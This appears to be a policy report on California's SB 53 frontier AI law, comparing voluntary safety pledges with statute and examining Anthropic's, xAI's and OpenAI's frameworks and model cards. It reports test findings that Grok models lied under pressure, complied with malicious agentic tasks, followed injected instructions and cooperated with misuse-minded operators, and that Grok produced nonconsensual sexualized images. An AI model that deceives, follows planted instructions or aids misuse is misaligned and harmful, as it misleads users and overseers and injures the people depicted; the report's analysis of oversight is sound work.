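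For a first offense, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop and sometimes to pay refunds. Large penalties generally come when a company violates an existing order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Customers cannot sue under the federal act, so enforcement depends on the FTC's priorities. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI after the September accord.

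Deception law, like SB 53, can give companies a reason to make vague promises. It also does not require them to publish a safety policy. However, the FTC can separately order companies to answer questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC could in principle ask about catastrophic risks in the same way. The answers would go first to the agency, which could publish its findings but would have to protect trade secrets.

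## Voluntary commitments compared with the law

Before SB 53 took effect, two sets of promises covered much of what the state laws now require. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models and publish the results. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. These promises went further than SB 53 in some respects, but there was no set penalty for breaking them.

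### The White House commitments

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (September 2023) announced a second group that included IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. Apple joined in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, of which the sixth is closest to SB 53's transparency report. Companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public release, covering its safety evaluations, its main limitations, its effects on societal risks such as discrimination, and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The text set no deadline, so a company that published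 its report months after a release could still claim to have complied.

The voluntary commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier," and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments would cover nearly every major model released since. If it meant the date of each model's release, they would not cover a model that only matched its best rival. The version for the second group of companies instead compared each new model with the company's own best model.

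Companies said the commitments would last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. California's SB 53 covers some of these issues but not discrimination or the labeling of AI-generated images, so it is unclear whether the law has ended any of the commitments.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories included most of the leading American developers, as well as companies from France, South Korea, China, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations joined in February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

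Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required the framework to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and give specific examples. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

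The companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. They also promised to share details with trusted parties, such as their home governments, when those details were too sensitive to publish. CSIS considers the Seoul text one of the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared and thinks this probably reflects negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

### How well companies kept their promises

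The most thorough study of the White House commitments is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the full team settled the rest.

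The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The average for the commitment to public reporting was 64%, but this overstates safety reporting because every company got credit for describing what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for reporting safety evaluations.

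Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study gives the average as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in one and full marks in the other. Either way, most companies had published nothing that earned credit.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of what they did, and some had good reason to keep their security practices secret. High scores can also mislead. The average for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models received credit automatically. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since the White House created no way to monitor them. They suggest, for example, requiring signatories to report after six months on what they have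 done.

The Seoul promise is easier to check because a company either published a framework or did not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies. The only American companies among the eight were IBM and Inflection. All the leading American developers had published a framework, although xAI's first version was only a draft.

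Some of the frameworks left out what the companies had promised in Seoul. By METR's count, nine of the 12 gave conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. Cohere's framework gave neither kind of condition.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, according to the study, but a company could have scored 54% by adopting the best practice already found among its peers on each criterion. The scores cover only the companies' written commitments and don't measure whether they kept them.

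In 2025, Google and OpenAI also published some system cards late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released its deep research tool in February and published a system card about three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and in May it opened a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1.

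Neither company faced a legal penalty for these delays. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer could face one for publishing its report three weeks late. Google's "experimental" label might still matter, because the law exempts models shared primarily for development or evaluation, but that exemption would be difficult to claim for a product offered to the public. Whether OpenAI had a valid reason to omit a card for GPT-4.1 would depend on how much computing power it had used to train the model. This test is clearer than the company's own opinion of what counts as frontier, but outsiders usually don't know the figure.

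### Pledges and statute side by side

The last column shows where a pledge asks for more than SB 53.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | SB 53 | Where a pledge goes further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 16 that chose to sign | 20 that chose to sign | Every frontier developer, with most duties only for large ones | Both include companies that train no frontier models |
| Published content | Report on each significant new model | Framework for severe risks | Framework on ten subjects; transparency report on each new frontier model | White House: societal risks and adversarial test results. Seoul: examples of intolerable risks |
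| Timing | No deadline for reports | Framework by February 2025 | Report no later than release; changed framework within 30 days | Neither |
| Duty to stop | None | No development or release if risks stay above the company's threshold | None, unless the company's framework contains one | Seoul |
| Freedom to change the text | Not addressed | Allowed, with public reasons | Allowed, with a published justification for material changes | Seoul: reasons for any change in approach |
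| Outside checking | Outside experts help test major releases; rewards for finding flaws | Outside evaluations considered "as appropriate" | Company discloses how far it used outside evaluators | White House |
| Consequence of breach | Criticism, or possibly a deception claim | Criticism, or possibly a deception claim | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Neither |

The pledges set higher standards for companies' conduct, while SB 53 is stricter about what they publish and when. This is probably because a company risks less by making an ambitious promise when nobody can fine it for breaking it. SB 53 also covers matters that neither pledge does, such as whistleblower protection and deadlines for reporting incidents to the state.

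### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of how much a company can still rewrite its voluntary commitments. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

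Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of Anthropic's plans are now public goals rather than firm commitments. In return, the company promised to publish more, including a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Outside experts will review these reports in certain circumstances.

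Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests had proved less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests couldn't show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended more powerful models were available.
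- Governments had acted slowly, and federal policy had come to favor competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

Anthropic mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

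In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

Anthropic's third reason is the most persuasive. If the company expected to break a promise, withdrawing it in advance and explaining why was more honest. The first reason is weaker, because a commitment to pause is most useful when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. The revision made Anthropic's policy more informative but less restrictive. Readers may learn more about the risks of a model that the earlier policy would have kept the company from releasing.

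SB 53 does not prevent a developer from dropping a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped one from its voluntary policy, which it keeps separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, but it could have done the same in the framework as long as it published a justification. The Seoul commitments allow changes on similar terms, although a company that no longer promises to stop has given up the strongest commitment it signed.

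Anthropic has kept revising the policy. According to the version history, it clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in May it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months, took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic updated the policy's web page on December 2. The site still offers the earlier versions, with marked-up copies showing the changes in each revision since 3.0.

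In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways in which it had not fully followed its first safety policy, such as finishing a round of evaluations three days late, and said that these lapses posed minimal risk. A company that published a similar list today about the framework that SB 53 requires would give the attorney general evidence of violations. The law could therefore discourage some voluntary disclosure, although hiding a violation would also carry legal risk.

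Developers can still exercise restraint voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). SB 53 did not require the pause and would not stop Anthropic from ending it.

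### The Summer 2026 safety index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some evidence of how companies behaved in the law's first five months. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

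The table shows the grades of the four highest-ranked companies, all of which are American or American-owned:

| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |

The institute grades OpenAI C+ in its text, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the minimum for that grade on the institute's scale. xAI was the only American company to fail.

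Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks. The reviewers still found that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and Meta's framework does not give its board power over deployment decisions. SB 53 allows all of this, as well as the timing that OpenAI disclosed for outside testing, which "was only completed after some period of broad internal use."

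The index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided commitments to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Under such conditions, one company's decision can weaken safeguards at the others. If Google relaxed a safeguard, for example, OpenAI could do the same, and Meta could then follow OpenAI.

The grades show little sign of broad improvement after SB 53 took effect, but they are a rough measure. The institute added two indicators about harmful incidents and military use, which could have lowered a company's grade even if its disclosures had improved. The institute is also an advocacy group, and one indicator records whether companies endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The framework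 details are more useful than small changes in the overall grades.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a baseline from just before the law took effect. The average score in its December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed the criteria. A later edition could show whether disclosure has improved.

### The influence of European rules

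Even a clear improvement in 2026 would be hard to credit to SB 53 alone. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. California's law took effect between those dates, and the same American companies had to prepare for both sets of rules. The Future of Life Institute links the updated frameworks to approaching American and European deadlines.

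Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code demands more of the framework's contents than SB 53 does. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires a company only to describe its thresholds, which "may" have several tiers. If an American company added measurable tiers to its framework, the EU code would be a likelier cause than SB 53. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

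EU rules also cover risks that SB 53 leaves out, such as large-scale manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The change may reflect European rules or the company's own research, but California did not require it.

California's influence is easier to see in the rules on publication. The EU code mainly requires companies to give their frameworks to a regulator, while SB 53 requires companies to publish them online. However, some of what now looks like compliance with either set of rules is what the leading American developers were already doing.

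The influences on Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework are difficult to separate. Its promise about revisions resembles a requirement in SB 53, but Anthropic presents the document as part of its response to SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code together.

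## xAI: from a missed pledge to a published framework

xAI, which develops the Grok models, was slow to publish safety documents when only its own promises required them. It has since published two frameworks with SB 53 in force or about to be, and reports on at least three models. However, its June 2026 framework gives outsiders much less to check than its December 2025 one. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence, but the company's safety documents from that year use the names xAI and SpaceXAI.

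### The record before SB 53

xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and so promised a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. That month it published only a draft, which covered future models that it was not yet developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but May passed without one.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. Google and OpenAI had been late in publishing some of their own cards that year, but xAI seemed at first to have skipped the card entirely. It later published one.

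xAI published a finished policy in August 2025. Within weeks it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and broke the policy's terms, according to company documents cited by The Information. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, had pointed out the violation and accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly." The Information's article appeared the week Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

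All of this happened before the law took effect on January 1, 2026, so xAI faced no set penalty. Today, each similar failure could cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million. Grok Code Fast 1 is the least certain example, because outsiders do not know whether xAI trained it with enough computing power for it to count as a frontier model.

### The December 2025 framework

xAI (2025) dated its first framework under SB 53 December 30, two days before the law took effect. The company stated that the document complied with the law and quoted the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. It also set two numerical limits for releasing a model, which SB 53 does not require:

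- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio.
- It must lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure.

In MASK, testers give the model a reason to lie, record its answer, and then ask separately what it believes. If the model holds a consistent belief but contradicted it under pressure, the answer counts as a lie. Grok 4, an earlier xAI model, had lied in 43% of cases, so the 50% limit allowed more lying than that model had shown.

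The limit on restricted questions is also weaker than it looks. If a model answered 5% of such requests and each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 requests would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse every version of one question and answer every version of another. But a low average answer rate can still leave a determined user with a good chance of getting something useful.

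Neither limit measures a model's capabilities. A model able to explain how to make a pathogen could meet the first limit by refusing to do so, and the second concerns honesty. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI named several capability tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It did not specify a score on any of them that would trigger stricter safeguards, though it planned to add more thresholds.

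Many of the framework's other provisions were optional. xAI "may" publish test results, notify the police of an imminent threat or shut down a dangerous system. The company also wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

In its summer index, which used evidence from before the June framework, the Future of Life Institute concluded that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision and that its thresholds were effectively non-binding. That is slightly harsh, because xAI called its two limits "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment, though the exception for benefits would have allowed it to bypass them. The company fell from fourth place to seventh in the index and received a D for its safety framework.

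### What changed in June 2026

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 takes its structure and much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice. It refers to "systemic" risks and no longer mentions California's law. xAI also removed the December text's two numerical limits, the names of all its tests and the names of the outside organizations that had helped it.

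It also made some firmer promises. xAI "will" carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The second promise is stronger than the December text, which allowed benefits to outweigh risks. However, xAI does not publish its criteria for acceptable risk, and it mentions thresholds and risk tiers without stating what they are.

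The table sets both frameworks against the subjects that SB 53 requires:

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | NIST, ISO and industry practices | NIST and ISO; EU code |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Two numerical limits, on refusals and honesty | Thresholds and risk tiers, without their contents |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, instructions to the model, filters | The same methods, "as appropriate" |
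| Review before release | Test results and safeguards; benefits may outweigh risks | Release only if xAI finds the risks acceptable |
| Outside assessment | Four named organizations; independent hacking tests | No outside evaluators of models |
| Updates | Before major new capabilities and after incidents | Periodic review; possible triggers for updating a model's report |
| Security of model weights | Protection against non-state thieves | Named security standards; goals that also consider state-sponsored attackers |
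| Incidents | xAI "may" notify the police | xAI "will" send authorities the reports that the law requires |
| Governance | Named role of "risk owner," audits, anonymous staff reports | Risk owners, legal and compliance reviews |
| Internal use | Review of risks such as evading oversight before extensive use | General rule on using models; no separate procedure |

The December framework touches on all ten subjects, but it has no real capability threshold and does not explain how xAI decides whether a modified model needs a new transparency report. The June framework is somewhat better on the second point because it lists events that may lead xAI to update a model's evaluation report.

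The June text has a clearer omission on outside assessment. A company must describe whether and how it uses outside evaluators, and xAI no longer includes that description. If it had stopped using them, it could have said so in one sentence. xAI could point to its SOC 2 evaluations, which outside accounting firms carry out, but those examine a company's security controls, not what its models can do.

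xAI also says little about internal use. Its promise to proceed only when risks are acceptable covers any "use of the model," which presumably includes use by its own staff. The company also mentions new evaluations if integrating a model into its systems raises the risk. But it dropped the December sentence about reviewing, before extensive internal use, whether a model might evade oversight, which is the danger SB 53 singles out.

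SB 53 also requires a justification for any material modification, and deleting every numerical limit was almost certainly material. The June framework does not explain the changes and includes only a general remark that xAI may revise its approach as it learns more. Zhu found no published explanation for any of the four xAI revisions in that study. If xAI did not publish a justification for the June changes elsewhere, it broke the law, although no authority has publicly accused it of doing so.

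### The case for and against xAI's framework

SB 53 requires only that a company describe its approach. xAI can argue that it described a complete process, from identifying risks to deciding whether to accept them, and that the law leaves the details to developers. Specific tests can also go out of date quickly. A company that commits to a particular benchmark may have to keep using it after its models can answer nearly every question, or publish a new framework each time it changes a test.

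There is also little sign that xAI dropped its limits to release a model that failed them. In July it reported that Grok 4.5 lied in 0.67% of cases on a modified version of MASK, far below the old limit of 50%. The model failed to refuse 2.1% of dangerous biology requests and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry requests, compared with the old limit of 5%. These tests were not quite the same as the ones the old limits were set for. For example, the modified version of MASK does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. But the results suggest that xAI could have kept both limits without delaying the release.

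xAI could have kept the December framework's limits as minimum standards and added the June framework's new process to them. Under the December framework, a MASK score of 60% would have given the attorney general a fairly simple case that xAI had broken its own rule. The June framework's promise to release only models with acceptable risks is hard to enforce because xAI alone decides what is acceptable and keeps its reasons private. The attorney general would have to obtain xAI's internal criteria and then show that the company had not applied them.

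The June framework is probably the better management plan because it covers more risks, including large-scale manipulation, and sets more ambitious security goals. But it is probably the worse disclosure, since the December text at least let readers compare a published score with a published limit.

### Reports on the 2026 Grok models

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a frontier model. xAI may have missed that deadline with Grok 4.20. The article *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet* dates the model's beta release to February 17, 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated April 7, seven weeks later, and states that the model was already available in the company's consumer apps. The card omits the model's release date, which the statute requires.

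xAI could argue that a beta is primarily a way to evaluate a model, which the law exempts. That argument would be weak if ordinary customers could use the beta as a product. The company might also have published the required information somewhere else in February. As of early December, the attorney general was not publicly known to have raised the matter.

The card itself is fairly informative and includes some unfavorable results. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in ordinary chats, but complied with 30% of malicious tasks when tested as an agent. In another test, attackers who hid instructions in material that the model read succeeded 33% of the time. When an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32% of the scenarios, twice Grok 4's rate.

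xAI also wrote that it had followed its framework in assessing dangerous capabilities and that outside evaluators had tested an early version of the model. It did not name the evaluators or report what they found. SB 53 requires only the extent of their involvement, so this may be enough.

Readers could check only one of the framework's two limits. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of the MASK cases, well below the 50% limit. For the 1 in 20 limit, xAI wrote that its filter refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge, but gave no percentage.

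The card also contains an error that understates the model's ability. According to the text, Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on a test of planning genetic cloning experiments, though the card's own results show the model scoring 67% and humans 60%. The mistake may be innocent, but nobody has to check a transparency report before a company publishes it.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated July 14, is longer but less useful for judging catastrophic risk. The company described its main purpose as setting out what the model can do, and much of the card compares Grok 4.5 with rival models at coding and office work. xAI mentioned neither its framework nor any outside safety testers. Outside firms did run some of the coding and office tests, but those tests were not about safety.

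xAI described Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the model's 65.5% score on the virology test was far below it or just short of it. In the earlier card, Grok 4.20 scored 54% against a human baseline of 22%, though xAI may have run the test differently the second time. xAI also called some general biology tests "review triggers." Grok 4.5 scored as high as 93.8% on these, but xAI did not disclose what score triggers a review or whether one took place.

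For Grok 4.20, xAI reported a manipulation test and an automated audit of whether the model would sabotage its operators. The Grok 4.5 card includes neither, although the framework that took effect two weeks earlier lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among its four main risks. The card does include results on honesty and flattery, which xAI treats as relevant to loss of control. It also reports how well the model can help with AI research, a subject the Future of Life Institute had criticized xAI for leaving out. xAI presented this ability as a strength and did not discuss whether it might be dangerous.

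In December, a MASK score below 50% was a condition for release, but in July xAI called the test a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result."

xAI was prompter with its next model. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, the same day that the company put the model on the European market, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Five days later xAI revised the card and listed its changes, which included corrected results on hacking, self-harm and honesty. Customers who relied on the first version had some wrong safety figures, but they could at least see which tests to look at again.

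Grok 4.3 appears in the charts of both later cards, but its own card is hard to find. If xAI released it as a new or substantially modified frontier model and published no report, that would be a clearer violation than publishing a card late for a beta.

### The sexualized images

SB 53 does not cover the harm that has caused xAI the most legal trouble. In December 2025 the company gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. By January users were making realistic sexualized pictures of people without their consent, including some who appeared to be children. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans and that xAI then limited the tools to paying users.

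xAI had published its first framework in the middle of this. In it, the company described Grok's public presence on X as a safety measure, because staff could watch what users did and respond quickly. That passage concerned the risks covered by the framework, so the image scandal did not necessarily contradict it. It does suggest that watching a public platform is a poor substitute for testing a product first.

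The images fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk for several reasons. They harmed people's privacy, dignity and safety, while the definition covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage. Each image would probably be a separate incident, so even thousands of victims would not meet the threshold of more than 50 injuries in a single incident. Even if a court combined them, Grok made the images at users' request, which is not a kind of incident the statute lists. The image generator also may not have been trained with enough computing power to qualify as a frontier model.

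xAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to discuss these images in its framework or reports. The April card mentions the image generator once, as a tool that Grok 4.20 can use, and has no results on sexualized images. In July the company did report that Grok 4.5 complied with none of the harmful requests in a child-safety test. But Grok 4.5 works mainly with text, so the result does not show how safe the image generator is.

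States have used consumer protection law instead. Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar suits on November 23, 2026. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company failed to stop Grok from making the images while promoting Grok and X as safe. In the complaint, Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones wrote that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature." Virginia also alleges that xAI misled people in January about new restrictions, because users could still make such images through a separate app and website.

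Part of Virginia's evidence comes from Grok's standing instructions, which xAI had published voluntarily. The state quotes lines telling the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Publishing such instructions is good practice, but their use as evidence could make companies more reluctant to do it.

New Mexico sued on December 1. The complaint runs 83 pages, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026). The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, including children, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company, according to *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Practices Act and on public nuisance law, which lets a state sue to stop conduct that harms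 the community.

No court has ruled on these allegations. In a statement quoted by Rankin, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had promptly tightened its protections when people found ways to misuse the tool. It also said it acts against users who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police. Bot Mutiny notes that in January, before these suits, Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

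Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation and New Mexico $5,000, far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but their suits could involve many more violations. Virginia would reach $1 million with 400 violations, and its attorney general says millions of residents with X accounts were misled. If a court counted one violation for each of a million people, Virginia's total would be $2.5 billion. Courts might count far fewer, but the suits could still cost the company more than any likely penalty under SB 53.

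Federal law covers some of the same conduct. Online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws apply to particular images and don't address whether a company tested its product before release.

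The reports to NCMEC show how much a competent recipient can improve confidential reporting. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, xAI wrote that in late 2025 the center had complained that the company's reports lacked details that would help the police. By January 10, 2026, the company had resubmitted its reports on 28,255 users and changed its systems so that later reports would include the information. This is xAI's own account, but it describes a recipient with enough reports and experience to recognize a bad one, which SB 53's reports to Cal OES still lack.

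Private plaintiffs can sue as well. Three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in March (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). California's attorney general announced an investigation of Grok in January, but by late November his office had given no update.

### The former engineer's suit

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California state court. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of Grok. The claim is unproven, and no response from xAI is publicly known.

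His legal protection would depend on what he reported and to whom. SB 53's special protection for safety staff would not cover a warning about discriminatory bias, because it would not concern a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law could cover it if he reasonably believed that the bias was illegal. That law could also protect a warning that xAI was breaking its own framework.

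In the December framework, xAI promised that employees could anonymously report failures to follow it, "with protections from retaliation." The June framework, which took effect about three weeks after the suit, mentions anonymous reporting channels and concerns raised by employees but does not repeat the promise about retaliation. The timing may be a coincidence. Employees keep their statutory rights, but retaliation would no longer break a promise in xAI's own framework.

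### Gaps that xAI's record exposes

The most serious gap is that a company can make its framework harder to enforce by deleting the details. Stein-Perlman could identify the Grok Code Fast 1 violation because xAI's policy was specific enough to check. The June framework is too vague for an outsider to do the same. New York's requirement for detail may help from January 1, 2027, and from 2028 an auditor under Illinois's law could at least check whether xAI had followed its unpublished risk criteria.

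No one in California's government is required to check for missing transparency reports. Seven weeks passed between Grok 4.20's reported beta and its model card, and the state keeps no register of releases that would have shown the delay. Requiring companies to notify Cal OES of each release, with a link to the transparency report, would add almost no burden. It would also force them to decide openly whether a beta counts as a release.

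Summaries of results need a standard to be useful. SB 53 has no template for risk assessments, so xAI could call Grok 4.5 "sub-threshold" without disclosing the threshold. The state could require companies to publish each threshold beside the result, with an exception for tests where the number would help an attacker.

The image lawsuits show a gap in disclosure that better frontier reports would not close. None of the three states' frontier laws would have required xAI to publish safety tests of its image generator before giving it to every Grok user. Virginia and Oregon sued about ten months after the public outcry, and Rankin notes that both complaints rely heavily on journalists' investigations. Legislators could require companies to publish such tests without calling the harm catastrophic, but they would have to base the duty on something other than computing power, such as what a product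 can do or how many people use it.

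## OpenAI's Astra releases and the duty to follow one's own framework

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. The framework OpenAI published under the law described risk tiers, but according to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released three models without assigning any of them a tier. The missing tiers alone are probably not a serious violation. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI did not publish a clear finding on the loss of human control over a model, one of the risks it had said it would assess.

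### The allegation and OpenAI's answer

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards mentions the tiers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules but that "you have to follow through."

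OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the two documents similarly when it announced the new one in May. This account explains why the system cards use the older framework's ratings, but not why they leave out the tiers.

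OpenAI has since had opportunities to add risk tiers. The change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists edits on September 22 and 29, including corrected health scores and appendices on two other GPT-6 models, but no addition of risk tiers. The allegation predates the GPT-6.2 models.

### How the two frameworks differ

OpenAI wrote the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework before SB 53 became law. It rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework applies to a model regardless of how much computing power OpenAI used to train it.

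OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet the legal definitions in SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. It has four risk categories, which only partly match the older areas:

| Risk category | Tiers in the new framework | Nearest ratings in the Preparedness Framework | Information in the Astra card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | High and Critical, close to Tiers 2 and 3 | Rated Critical |
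| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High and Critical for biology and chemistry, close to Tiers 2 and 3 | Biological tests, some by outside evaluators |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None | No tier to report |
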